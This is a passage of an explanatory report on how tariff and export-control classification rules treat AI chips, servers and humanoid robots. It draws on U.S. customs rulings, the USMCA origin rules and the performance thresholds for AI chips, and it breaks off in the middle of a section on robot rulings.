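# How product classification rules misfire on AI hardware, robots and drones, and what that teaches drafters of AI export controls

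## How do customs and export rules decide what a product is?

Customs classification assigns every traded product a code from an official list. Governments use the code to set duties, apply quotas and exemptions, and compile trade statistics. Export control classification uses a separate list to determine which goods need a licence before they leave the country. An AI accelerator, a processor such as a GPU built to do many AI calculations in parallel, falls under both systems, which describe it in very different terms. Officials wrote most customs categories before anyone sold AI accelerators, humanoid robots or autonomous drones, so customs officers have to fit these products into descriptions meant for older ones.

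### The customs code

Customs codes come from the Harmonized System (HS), an international product list that took effect on January 1, 1988. The World Customs Organization (WCO), an intergovernmental body, maintains it. More than 200 countries and customs unions base their tariffs on it, according to the WCO's announcement *The 2022 edition of the Harmonized System Nomenclature is now available online*.

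A customs code runs from broad to narrow. The WCO's *Harmonized System* (2024) uses wheat as its example. The first two digits of 1001 give the chapter, cereals, and all four give the heading, wheat and meslin (a mix of wheat and rye). Two further digits mark the subheading. The whole list has 96 chapters, a little over 1,200 four-digit headings and about 5,600 six-digit groups. The chapters go roughly from raw goods to finished ones, with live animals in chapter 1, hides in chapter 41 and leather footwear in chapter 64. AI hardware mostly falls under chapter 84 (machinery) or chapter 85 (electrical equipment).

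Countries that use the Harmonized System (HS) share the first six digits of its product codes, and each may add its own digits after that. The American version, the Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States (HTSUS), extends the codes to eight and ten digits and attaches duty rates. The HS treaty sets no rates, so two countries can classify a product the same way and tax it very differently.

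In the United States, the importer first chooses a product's tariff code, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) then fixes the final classification. Since a 1993 law, importers have had to use "reasonable care" in choosing the code. CBP's beginner's guide, *What Every Member of the Trade Community Should Know About: Tariff Classification* (2004), warns that a wrong code can lead to delay and extra duty, and a careless one to seizure or penalties.

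### The General Rules of Interpretation

Classifiers choose a product's code by applying six General Rules of Interpretation in strict order. Michael R. Smiszek, who writes on customs law, explains that they may use Rules 2 to 6 only when the product makes it necessary. A complete fishing rod needs only Rule 1, because heading 9507 covers it.

Under Rule 1, the words of the four-digit headings and the legal notes to each section and chapter determine how a product is classified. Chapter titles have no legal force. The notes can widen a heading, narrow it or exclude a product from it before any later rule applies.

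Classifiers must also compare headings only with other headings. U.S. Customs and Border Protection illustrates this with an electric toothbrush, which could belong in heading 8509 (household appliances with a motor) or heading 9603 (brushes). Heading 9603 has a subheading for "toothbrushes", but classifiers may not consider subheadings until they have chosen the heading. They then follow the same procedure to choose a subheading, as Rule 6 requires.

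Rule 2 covers mixtures and incomplete goods. A bicycle shipped in pieces is still classified as a bicycle, and so is one without its saddle and tyres, if what arrives has the essential character of a bicycle.

Rule 3 covers goods that seem to fall under two or more headings. Under its first test, 3(a), the heading with the more specific description applies, and a heading that names a product is more specific than one that names a class of products. An electric shaver therefore belongs in heading 8510, which names shavers, and not with household appliances in general. The WCO's *General rules for the interpretation of the harmonized system* gives a less obvious example, a tufted carpet made for cars. Customs classifies it as a carpet, not a car accessory, because "carpet" identifies it more exactly.

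That test fails when each heading describes only part of the product, as with a flashlight and a radio in one housing. Rule 3(b) then classifies the whole by the component that gives it its essential character. The HS doesn't define "essential character". The WCO's commentary lists factors such as bulk, weight, value and the component's role in the use of the goods, but the officer decides how to weigh them, so two careful officers could easily disagree about the flashlight-radio.

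If no component stands out, Rule 3(c) picks whichever heading comes last in numerical order. An equal mix of barley (heading 1003) and oats (heading 1004) is therefore classified as oats. This tie-break is arbitrary, but it exists so that there is always an answer. Rule 4 covers products that the earlier rules can't classify, and places them with the goods to which they are "most akin". CBP expects officers to need it very rarely. Rule 5 covers carrying cases and packaging.

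### Uses, parts and leftovers

Some headings classify a product by its use. The American schedule has its own rule for these headings, based on the principal use, in the United States at about the time of import, of the class of goods to which the product belongs, so one buyer's unusual plans make no difference. A similar rule for machines, Note 8 to Chapter 84, classifies a machine with several purposes as if its principal purpose were its only one. If the machine has no principal purpose, or if no heading describes that purpose, it normally goes to heading 8479.

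In chapters 84 and 85, a part that has its own heading is generally classified there, whatever machine it goes into, so an electric motor for a washing machine is classified as an electric motor. A part without its own heading is classified with the machine for which it is solely or principally suitable, often in a dedicated parts heading, such as 8473 for computers. A component that is essential to a computer and useless outside one may therefore not legally be a computer part, if it has its own heading.

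Heading 8479 is a residual heading for goods "not specified or included elsewhere". Heading 8543 does the same for electrical machines. The HS has to cover every traded good, so it needs residual categories at every level, and a product that no drafter foresaw still gets a code. But a residual code gives almost no information about a product. A rule written for one product in the heading will also cover all the unrelated products there, unless the drafter narrows it.

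### Explanatory notes and rulings

The WCO also publishes the Explanatory Notes, five volumes of commentary on the scope of each heading. They are the official international interpretation, but they are only persuasive in American law, while some other countries give them the same force as the legal text. A committee of member countries votes on disputed classifications. Its decision does not bind the countries in dispute unless they have agreed to be bound, so countries that use the same six-digit list can still classify a product differently. The WCO amends the list only every five years.

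An importer who wants certainty can ask U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) for a ruling, a written decision on how a described product is classified. Rulings whose numbers begin with NY come from the agency's commodity specialists in New York, and those that begin with HQ come from headquarters. According to an archived CBP page on electronic requests, an answer usually takes 30 days.

*Administrative Rulings* in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations) makes a ruling binding on all Customs and Border Protection (CBP) staff until the agency modifies or revokes it. The ruling applies only to articles identical to the sample or description in the request, and under the regulation, other importers should not rely on it. Once a ruling has been in effect for 60 days, CBP must publish a proposal and take public comments for 30 days before overturning it. An importer who disagrees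 with a classification at the border can protest, then take the dispute to the Court of International Trade and then to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, according to *The Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States and Tariff Classification*. A ruling is therefore good evidence of how CBP classified one product on one date, but weaker evidence of how it will classify another.

### What counts as a computer

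Heading 8471 covers computers under the name "automatic data processing machines". Note 6(A) to Chapter 84 defines these by four abilities, and a machine needs all of them. It must be able to:

1. store its program or programs, and at least the data it immediately needs to run them;
2. be "freely programmed in accordance with the requirements of the user";
3. perform arithmetical computations that the user specifies; and
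4. run, without human intervention, a program that requires it to change its own execution by logical decision along the way.

Rulings from before 2022 cite the same definition under its old number, Note 5(A). Mondaq's *Shiny New Machines* reports that changes to the American schedule took effect on January 27, 2022. A new Note 5 now covers lines for slitting metal, and the definition is at Note 6(A), as it is in the WCO's international text.

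Disputes are usually about the meaning of "freely programmed". In *Optrex America v. United States* (2007), the Federal Circuit upheld CBP's reading of the phrase. Under that reading, a machine qualifies if people can write applications for it, it places no artificial limits on those applications, and it accepts new ones that let users handle data as they see fit.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Classification of Cryptocurrency Miners* (2020), ruling HQ H310388 of July 28, 2020, kept a mining machine built around graphics cards out of heading 8471, which covers computers, and reviewed CBP's earlier decisions. CBP had classified the Palm VII, a handheld organiser with a 16 MHz processor and 2 megabytes of working memory, as a computer (HQ 964880, December 21, 2001). It did not classify Sony's far more powerful PlayStation 2 as one, because proprietary blocks stopped the console from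 running ordinary software (HQ 964682, July 15, 2002). A hospital system for archiving images also failed, partly because its licence prohibited users from adding software (HQ H026665, July 9, 2008). In these cases the result depended on a software lock or a licence term rather than on computing power, and a manufacturer can change a lock or a licence without touching the hardware.

Note 6(E) excludes from the heading any machine that contains a computer, or works with one, and performs "a specific function other than data processing", even if the machine has all four abilities. Such a machine goes under the heading for its function, or under a residual heading if its function has none. For example, a washing machine with a processor inside is still classified as a washing machine.

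U.S. Customs and Border Protection used the same note, then numbered 5(E), to classify Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot that greets customers, in *Request for Internal Advice on Tariff Classification of the SoftBank PEPPER Robot* (ruling HQ H301814, July 13, 2020). The agency had too little information to tell whether Pepper met the definition of a computer, but found that it didn't need to decide. Pepper's function was mimicking human speech and expressions, so the agency placed it in heading 8479, which also covers rope-making machines. The note is hard to apply when a machine's function resembles data processing. Spinning a drum of laundry is clearly a different function, but that is much less clear for recognising a face or holding a conversation.

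### Export control numbers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, maintains the American export control list. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter gives the product group, such as A for systems, equipment and components or E for technology. Technology here means know-how, which has no customs code. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers containing them. Base's *Group A — Systems, Equipment & Components*, a public copy of part of the list, lists 3A090 between laboratory equipment and missile-related parts. Base's *ECCN 4E001* includes national security, missile technology and regional stability among the reasons for controlling computer technology.

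Customs headings mostly name a type of product, while ECCNs for high-end electronics usually set measurable limits, because the two lists serve different purposes. A tariff has to sort all goods, and the word "computer" is enough to classify both a laptop and a supercomputer. An export control on computers targets the few that would help a foreign military or weapons programme, and those differ from the rest mainly in speed.

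The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was setting performance limits long before AI chips. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced a measure in millions of theoretical operations per second with one in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second (calculations on numbers with a decimal point). The change carried out a December 2005 agreement among the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. Performance limits need this sort of upkeep because both the threshold and the formula behind it become outdated as chips get faster.

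The entry for AI chips, ECCN 3A090, has changed often. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced it in October 2022, rewrote it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and was still correcting its text in February 2025 in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The 2023 rule also changed how the list covers products that belong in another ECCN but contain a controlled chip or match one in performance. The 2022 version covered them with a general phrase about anything meeting the performance parameters, which the 2023 rule replaced with new ".z" paragraphs in nine named ECCNs. These paragraphs write the overlap into the list, whereas customs law uses tie-breaks to put each product under a single heading.

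### Total processing performance, and the H200

The yardstick for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, and including it stops a chip from scoring higher merely by working on shorter, less precise numbers.

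A tariff measure now uses the formula as well. The annex to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, a proclamation of January 14, 2026, gives the example of a TPP of 4,800, which is also the main threshold in ECCN 3A090. A chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts, and if it has several processing units, their results add up. The figures must be for "dense" calculations, which don't use sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero.

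That last condition matters a lot for the H200, a data-centre accelerator from the American chip designer Nvidia. Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,979 trillion at 16 bits. Both figures assume sparsity and are twice the dense rates.

| Bit length | Data sheet (trillions per second) | Dense rate | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,958 (with sparsity) | 1,979 | 15,832 |
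| 16 | 1,979 (with sparsity) | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| 32 | 67 | 67 | 2,144 |
| 64 | 34 | 34 | 2,176 |

The H200's TPP is therefore about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Counting sparsity would have doubled it to about 31,700. Exporters must state the total TPP of each item when they apply for a licence to ship AI hardware, according to regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. Anyone can check the number from the brochure. But it is a theoretical peak and doesn't account for how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which often limits real AI work.

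The January 2026 tariff combines the two classification systems in one rule and adds memory speed as a separate test. A product must fall in customs subheading 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 and be or contain a logic chip within set performance bands. One band covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The proclamation names no chip, but the H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800, falls within that band. The 25 percent duty took effect on January 15, 2026, with exemptions for many uses, including American data centres.

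### How a rule misfires

The text of any rule that relies on categories like these can fail to match its purpose. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers things its purpose does not require. For example, the WCO classifies a beef burger in a bun, packed with French fries, as prepared meat, so a duty meant for beef would also apply to the potatoes.

A rule is under-inclusive when it fails to cover things that its purpose requires it to cover. For example, customs rules classify a boxed spaghetti dinner containing a sachet of grated cheese as pasta, so a cheese quota would not apply to the cheese in the box.

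A side effect is a consequence that a classification has under another rule that uses the same code. For example, a tie-break unrelated to farming classifies the equal mix of barley and oats as oats. Trade statistics would then record the whole shipment as oats, and a limit on oat imports would apply to the barley.

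## Is an AI accelerator a chip, a part or a computer?

For customs purposes, an AI accelerator can be a chip, a computer part or a computer. Its classification depends on which other components are built into the imported product, not on its speed. A processor on its own falls under heading 8542 (integrated circuits). A board built around it usually falls under subheading 8473.30 (computer parts). A board that also has a central processor and working memory falls under 8471.50 (processing units), the same code as racks that hold dozens of such boards. The United States charges no ordinary duty on boards or servers under 8473.30 or 8471.50, so the distinction starts to matter when another rule, such as an extra tariff or a trade preference, uses the same codes.

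### Chips and boards

A part that has its own tariff heading is classified under that heading, and this rule covers bare and packaged chips. The legal note that U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) quoted in its 2020 ruling on cryptocurrency miners makes a few exceptions, but heading 8542, which covers integrated circuits, is not among them. A GPU chip is therefore classified as an integrated circuit, not a server part, even if it is useless outside an AI server.

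Once a manufacturer mounts the chip on a board with its own memory and power circuits, two codes could apply. Subheading 8473.30 covers parts and accessories of computers, and 8471.80 covers "other units" of computers. Under Note 6(C) to Chapter 84, a device is a unit if it is of a kind used solely or principally in a computer system, connects to the central processor directly or through other units, and exchanges data in a form the system can use. A device that meets all three conditions belongs with computers in heading 8471, even if it is imported separately.

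U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified an external graphics box, the AORUS RTX 5090 AI Box, as a part under 8473.30.5100 in *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025), ruling NY N352984 of September 17, 2025. The box contains one of Nvidia's fastest consumer GPUs and plugs into a desktop or laptop to speed up games, 3D modelling and AI work. It also adds network, display and USB ports.

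The agency gave no reason for choosing 8473.30. The box connects to a computer by cable and trades data with it, so it seems it could qualify as a unit. Perhaps the agency treated it as an accessory because the importer described it as a device that "enhances" a host computer, but that is a guess.

On that date, the box's subheading was exempt from the additional 20 percent "reciprocal" tariff on goods from Taiwan, but the importer still owed 50 percent on the value of the aluminium in the box.

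U.S. Customs and Border Protection gave a fuller explanation to SambaNova Systems, which makes AI processors, in *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (ruling NY N328251, October 14, 2022). The Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit is a chassis that sits in a rack beside a host server and takes over AI calculations. SambaNova planned to import the chassis with its main circuit board, risers, power supplies and fans, then add its two processors, memory, firmware and interface cards in the United States.

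CBP wrote that a working machine would meet the conditions in Note 6(C). The chassis as imported could not work because it lacked essential pieces, so the agency treated it as a part. SambaNova had asked for the subheading for printed circuit assemblies. The agency rejected that because a chassis with power supplies and several boards is more than one assembly, and chose 8473.30.5100, the subheading for other parts. Chinese goods in that subheading were subject to an additional 25 percent duty at the time.

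CBP did not cite the rule on incomplete goods, but the outcome fits it, since an accelerator without its processors is missing much more than a bicycle without its saddle. The company could probably have changed the classification code by installing the processors, memory, firmware and interface cards before shipping instead of after.

### Motherboards and compute trays

A motherboard with enough components on it is itself a computer. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a modular CPU card from Ireland* (ruling NY 869571, December 12, 1991) shows that a processor alone is not enough. Intel's card held a 486 processor and some cache memory, and slotted into the mainboard of one line of desktop computers. The agency classified it as a part because it didn't meet the legal definition of a computer. The card had no BIOS, the program that starts a computer, so it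 had no instructions for handling data. It also had no controllers for a keyboard, screen or disk, so a user couldn't program it, and no working memory to store the data a program needs.

CBP classified a consumer motherboard as a part in *The tariff classification and country of origin of a motherboard from Taiwan* (ruling NY N319749, June 11, 2021). The board had a BIOS, onboard graphics, sound and wireless networking, but its importer fitted the processor and memory after arrival. CBP reached the opposite result in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (ruling NY N303818, May 1, 2019) for a server board that ZT Systems imported with two Intel Xeon processors and at least 8 gigabytes of memory already installed.

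In the newest ruling, *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (NY N362742, July 14, 2026), CBP classified a small board that manufacturers can use for AI under subheading 8471.50. The board is built around AMD's AI Max+ 395, a chip that combines a central processor and a GPU, and it also carries 32 gigabytes of memory, network controllers and storage connectors.

| Ruling | Processor installed | Working memory installed | Input and output connections | Code |
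|---|---|---|---|---|
| NY 869571 (1991) | Yes | No | No | 8473.30 |
| NY N303818 (2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8471.50 |
| NY N319749 (2021) | No | No | Yes | 8473.30 |
| NY N362742 (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8471.50 |

The officers who wrote the 2019, 2021 and 2026 rulings did not explain their reasons, but the pattern matches the 1991 reasoning. A board counts as a processing unit if it can store and run programs when it arrives, and the power of its GPU hardly matters. The board with AMD's chip, which has a modest GPU, is classified as a processing unit, while the much faster boxed RTX 5090 is classified as an accessory.

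A computer doesn't become a part because it depends on other equipment. ViewSonic sold a slot-in PC that drew its power from certain ViewSonic displays and worked only with them, and argued that it was an accessory. U.S. Customs and Border Protection headquarters disagreed in *Request to reconsider NY N304480 (June 11, 2019)* (ruling HQ H308723, May 11, 2022). The module had a processor, memory, storage and Windows 10, and users could install the software they wanted. Headquarters compared the module without a display to an ordinary computer that is unplugged. It also relied on a U.S. rule that a specific heading prevails over a heading for parts.

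That reasoning applies to the compute tray, the shelf-like module manufacturers use to build AI servers. A tray needs a rack for power and cooling, much as ViewSonic's module needed a display. U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified trays for an Nvidia system under 8471.50 in *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), ruling NY N359764 of March 31, 2026.

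### Racks

The same ruling covers the finished rack, the GB300 NVL72, which holds 18 trays, a cooling system, a power module and networking equipment. Each tray has two central processors, four GPUs and up to 480 gigabytes of memory, so the rack has 36 central processors and 72 GPUs. The importer had asked about origin, not classification, so CBP accepted its proposed code, 8471.50.0150, in a few sentences.

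One of the most powerful AI systems on sale therefore has the same ten-digit code as the small AMD motherboard and an ordinary Dell PowerEdge server. The agency classified the server three days later in *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (ruling NY N360000, April 3, 2026).

Heading 8471 has a subheading, 8471.49, for computers that arrive as whole systems. Such a system must include an input unit, such as a keyboard, and an output unit, such as a display. A data-centre rack normally has neither, which may be why nobody raised this subheading.

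A rack that contains servers can also fall outside 8471.50 because of what the rack does as a whole. In ruling NY N342790 of October 21, 2024, U.S. Customs and Border Protection considered a tape library whose rack contained processing servers. The servers only controlled the reading and writing of tape cartridges, and the agency classified the rack as a storage unit under 8471.70.

### Eight graphics cards that did not make a computer

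CBP's ruling HQ H310388 of July 28, 2020 shows that a machine with eight GPUs does not necessarily count as a computer, even if a board with a processor and memory does. The machine, the Pandaminer B3 Plus, consisted of a case, a control board, fans and eight GTX 1060 gaming graphics cards, and had Ethernet, HDMI and USB ports. Giga Watt imported the machines between June and September 2017 to mine cryptocurrency, which means competing with other machines to guess a number that completes a block of transactions and earns a reward.

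CBP classified the miners in subheading 8543.70.99, for electrical machines not covered elsewhere, which carried a 2.6 percent duty in 2017. Lexon Insurance, which had guaranteed Giga Watt's duties, protested, arguing that the miners were computers under heading 8471 or, failing that, computer parts under heading 8473.

The agency agreed that the miners met three of the four conditions in the definition of a computer. The dispute was over the fourth, whether users could freely program the miners. Under the *Optrex* test, this means that the machine accepts new applications without artificial limits. The trial court in *Optrex* also said that application programs are not "fixed", because users can install or delete them.

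A Pandaminer's owner could not add programs to it or attach a disk. To set it up, the owner downloaded the mining software on another computer, entered a digital wallet's address and sent the settings over the network. The machine, which had a little flash memory for its settings, then took data from a mining pool and performed calculations. Lexon pointed out that the miner ran a form of Linux, an open operating system, and could mine several currencies. The agency answered that Linux made no difference if users couldn't add programs. As for the choice of currencies, the World Customs Organization's Explanatory Notes exclude a machine that runs only fixed programs, even when the user can choose among several.

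CBP also relied on an older and weaker idea, that a computer is a general-purpose machine. CBP noted that the miner couldn't run a word processor, a spreadsheet or a virus scanner, and couldn't display graphics. The comparison came from HQ 952862 of November 1, 1994, on Teklogix data-collection devices, which relied on computer glossaries from 1989 and 1993. Running a spreadsheet is a poor test for a data-centre machine, because hardly anyone would want to do it on an AI server, which passes only because its owner could install the software.

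Lexon's fallback argument also failed. To decide whether the miners' principal use was as computer parts, CBP looked at factors such as how sellers market the product and what buyers expect. The seller advertised a "professional altcoin mining device". An ordinary computer configured the miner, but the miner then worked alone. No heading describes the calculation of hashes (the guesses that mining requires), so CBP classified the miner under heading 8543. It had reached the same result for other miners in two headquarters rulings of December 11, 2019.

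### An accelerator that serves one model

The miner's problem could recur with AI hardware. Suppose a company imports a sealed box of GPUs that runs one language model. Customers send it text over a network and get text back, but they cannot load their own software. On the reasoning in H310388, the box is not a computer, because only the maker can write applications for it, the restriction is deliberate, and the box accepts no new programs. The same GPUs in an open server would be part of a computer.

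The maker might reply that a language model takes instructions in ordinary language, so every prompt amounts to a small program. CBP's treatment of the miner makes that a hard argument to win. The miner's owners also gave it instructions, including which currency to mine, and CBP saw these as settings for a fixed program. Offering customers a choice of five models would probably not help either, given the Explanatory Notes on fixed programs. A box that let customers load any model would be a closer case, because the file of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) could be either a program that the customer installs or data that a fixed program reads.

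Connecting an accelerator to a host server might change its classification. CBP wrote that a working SambaNova machine would meet Note 6(C) without asking whether users could program it freely, because that condition applies to computers, not to units attached to them. A single-model accelerator that takes its work from a host server could therefore be a unit of heading 8471, while the same accelerator standing alone on a network could be in heading 8543 with the miners. In the miner's case, the other computer supplied only the settings, whereas a host server would supply every request. None of these rulings decides the question, and CBP could classify a real product differently.

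The January 2026 chip tariff applies only to products of 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, so an accelerator in heading 8543 would not be subject to it, however fast it was. A chip with a single model built into its circuits, if imported by itself, would be an integrated circuit, so the programming test would not apply to it.

### A Taiwanese rack with North American status

The GB300 NVL72 ruling shows how much can depend on a tray's classification code. Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, planned to assemble the racks in Mexico. On March 16, 2026, its Texas company asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection what the racks' country of origin was and whether they qualified under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020. Workers in Mexico would place Taiwanese compute trays in a rack with a cooling manifold, fill the manifold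 with coolant, add the power module and network switch, run the cables, and test the result. The other components came from China, Taiwan and Vietnam.

American law determines origin differently for different purposes. For trade remedies, which are additional duties aimed at particular countries, CBP looks for a "substantial transformation", meaning work that gives an article a new name, character or use. It found that the work in Mexico does not substantially transform the trays, which do the essential processing and give the rack its character. The rack is therefore Taiwanese for these duties.

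The USMCA has its own tests, one of which requires the foreign components of many products to change tariff code during production in North America. The trays entered Mexico under 8471.50 and the racks left under the same code. If the trays had been classified as parts under 8473.30, the racks might have passed.

The rack still qualified under General Note 11(p) of the American tariff schedule. The note lists goods that customs must treat as originating when they arrive from another USMCA country, "notwithstanding any other provisions of this note". One entry is "Digital processing units", with the code 8471.50. Customs found that the trays and the rack fit this name because their processors work digitally. The processors in every modern server also work digitally, so the name barely narrows the code.

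Goods can qualify as North American under the USMCA without being manufactured or processed there. In *USMCA Eligibility of Chinese Components; General Note 11(p)* (ruling HQ H312426, August 7, 2020), U.S. Customs and Border Protection deemed all of the Chinese computer equipment at issue to originate in North America, although workers in Mexico would only sort, pack and ship it.

CBP may have gone too far with part of the shipment, the network equipment of subheading 8517.62. The list, as the ruling reproduces it, covers parts of such equipment (8517.70) but not the equipment itself. CBP reasoned that heading 8517 was on the list, which seems to confuse a heading with one of its subheadings.

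The same importer then asked whether its goods also escaped the Section 301 duties, which the United States imposes on Chinese products under the Trade Act of 1974. In *Section 301 Measures; Chinese Origin; USMCA* (ruling HQ H313369, September 11, 2020), CBP answered that they did not. Repacking had not transformed the goods, so they were still Chinese and subject to the 25 percent duty. The only exception was the network equipment, which was not on the Section 301 list. The Section 301 notes had already addressed this problem by applying the duty even to Chinese goods that qualify for special treatment under a trade agreement.

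### Why negotiators wrote the list

The list comes from *Annex 308.1* of NAFTA, which took effect in 1994. Canada, Mexico and the United States agreed there to lower their ordinary tariffs on computer goods to a common level. For complete computers and "Digital Processing Units", then subheading 8471.91, the target was 3.9 percent, or less if any of the three countries agreed to a lower rate in world trade talks. The cuts would come in five equal annual steps from January 1, 1999. Computer parts would be duty-free from the start. Once a country's rate matched the common one, that country would treat any listed good arriving from another member as originating there, wherever it was made.

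That last step makes sense only after the others. Members of a free trade area normally keep their own tariffs on goods from outside. A footnote in a course unit from the Jean Monnet Program (2006), a law-school research programme, explains that without rules of origin, foreign goods would enter through the member with the lowest tariff and then cross the other borders duty-free. If every member charges the same tariff, importers gain nothing by choosing where to enter, and checking origin is wasted effort. The course unit prints the annex under the title "Mini-Customs Union in the NAFTA".

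Before the common rate, importers had a large incentive to route goods through the member country with the lowest tariff. *Learning from Computers* (Pawlak 1995) reports that Mexico charged a 20 percent tariff on computers, while the United States charged 3.9 percent. Under the common rate, an Asian manufacturer shipping $1,000 of computers to Mexico would save $161. It could also move components back and forth for assembly without proving where each one came from, and the three customs services would have less to check.

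In a recent dispute over origin, American customs officers had billed Honda $17 million for Civics assembled in Canada, after deciding that engines built in Ohio contained no North American value. Canada's customs service had disagreed. Pawlak was a student arguing for wider use of the computer rule, and he relied on a Commerce Department computer trade specialist for his examples, so he is not a neutral source on what the negotiators intended. However, the order of the steps in the annex supports his account.

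Chips, under heading 8542, are in the second table of *Annex 308.1*. For goods in that table, the three countries cut their tariffs to zero immediately but did not deem anything to originate. The zero tariff alone doesn't explain the difference, because tariffs on computer parts also went to zero immediately, and those parts are in the first table. General Note 11(p) has no entry for 8542 either, so a Taiwanese GPU passing through Mexico gains North American status on a board but not as a loose chip.

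The wording remained after the conditions that justified it were gone. The three countries updated the codes in the annex as the Harmonized System changed, but the USMCA kept the list with its 1990s product names. Under the annex, a country had to apply the common tariff before it could treat any product as originating. The text of General Note 11(p) that CBP quotes does not include that condition.

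For years this mattered little because the ordinary American duty on processing units had fallen to zero. The main benefit left from claiming USMCA status was an exemption from the merchandise processing fee, a customs charge included in the eCFR's definition of a USMCA claim. Then, in early 2025, the United States put a 25 percent tariff on Mexican goods that did not comply with the USMCA. Importers began claiming USMCA status for goods that were already duty-free. As a result, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Notice for USMCA Eligibility*, the bureau had to change how it processed trade data in July 2025.

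The benefit of that status to Pegatron is less clear. Its racks are Taiwanese for trade remedies, and CBP expressly left open which additional duties applied to them. The 2025 exemption was more useful for the many servers that count as Mexican. Mexico's exports under 8471.50 grew by 179 percent in a year, according to Ernesto Stein and Phil Lovegren in the Atlantic Council's *Mexico can turn USMCA pressure into an industrial opportunity*. One AI server maker they visited had more than 2,000 suppliers, but the only Mexican ones provided packaging, transport and services.

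Stein and Lovegren attribute the exports to the ordinary rule on changes of code, which they call unusually lenient for servers. In their example, a motherboard with its processors installed enters Mexico as a part, under 8473.30, and leaves inside a server, under 8471.50. CBP's motherboard rulings suggest that a board with processors and memory already falls under 8471.50. If so, the code would not change, and the server would qualify only through the list of deemed goods. In the Atlantic Council article, they propose requiring servers to contain a minimum share of North American value, perhaps 5 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2035. The list overrides the other origin rules, so this requirement would have no effect on servers unless the negotiators also removed 8471.50 from the list.

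## Is a robot a machine, a computer, a toy or a teaching model?

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has placed robots under at least five tariff headings since 2009, none of them the heading for computers. A server's code depends on its components, but a robot's depends mostly on what the robot is for, which is hard to settle when its owner can program it to do something else. In 2009 CBP classified a talking humanoid as a teaching model, free of duty. In 2025 a company wanted humanoids for much the same job, and CBP classified them as machines not specified elsewhere, under a code subject to a tariff on aluminium.

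### A humanoid for museums

Engineered Arts, a British company, built RoboThespian as an exhibit for museums and science centres. It is 1.7 metres tall, with an aluminium frame, a clear plastic shell and 31 moving axes, and visitors use a touch screen to choose the talks it gives. U.S. Customs and Border Protection considered headings for toys, fairground amusements, shop-window mannequins, machines not specified elsewhere and demonstration models in ruling HQ H050116, *Tariff classification and country of origin for a humanoid robot* (March 26, 2009).

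Legal notes exclude toys and amusements (chapter 95) from the chapters for instruments and machines, and they exclude instruments (chapter 90) from the chapters for machines. A classifier therefore has to rule out a toy, then an instrument, before classifying a robot as a machine.

RoboThespian was not a toy. Under *Ideal Toy Corp. v. United States*, a 1977 customs court decision, CBP asks whether an article's amusement is incidental to its usefulness or its usefulness is incidental to its amusement, and this robot's entertainment was a means of teaching visitors. It was not a fairground amusement either. CBP had classified Disney's robots for Pirates of the Caribbean and the Hall of Presidents as fairground amusements in 1997 (NY B87575) because Disney used them only in theme parks.

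That left heading 9023, for apparatus "designed for demonstrational purposes" and "unsuitable for other uses". The schedule doesn't define "demonstrational", so CBP looked up "demonstrate" in a dictionary, found "to point out", and reasoned that a robot giving a talk about robots does that. To find the robot unsuitable for other uses, CBP relied on an email in which the maker said it was "aimed solely at the science education sector". The robot met this condition because its maker sold it for one purpose, though nothing in the ruling suggests that the hardware couldn't have greeted customers in a bank.

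### Robots with too many uses

SoftBank wanted the same heading for Pepper, its wheeled greeting robot, arguing that customers bought it for demonstrations and tours. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) refused in ruling HQ H301814 of July 13, 2020. It pointed to SoftBank's own forecast that, of the units deployed over the next year, about half would run one of two applications, for promoting products or greeting visitors, a quarter would be used to develop new applications, and a quarter would go to academic settings. CBP also cited an online video in which Pepper helped a shopper compare coffee makers. These uses set Pepper apart from the heading's official examples, such as cutaway engines and dummies for practising the kiss of life, which have no alternative uses.

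As a fallback, SoftBank proposed the heading for computers. Pepper's owners can write applications for it in several languages, which might have satisfied the "freely programmed" condition, but the specific-function note excluded the robot from that heading. Pepper was classified under the residual heading 8479, with a duty of 2.8 percent.

The AgiBot ruling is the closest match to RoboThespian. Faraday Future, a Californian electric-car company, asked about four robots made by AgiBot in China. Two are humanoids, the A2 Ultra (169 cm, 69 kg) and the smaller X2 Ultra, and two are robot dogs, the D1 Ultra and the D1 Edu. Faraday Future planned to use them only to receive guests, lead tours and explain vehicle technology and robotics, which is roughly what RoboThespian did in museums.

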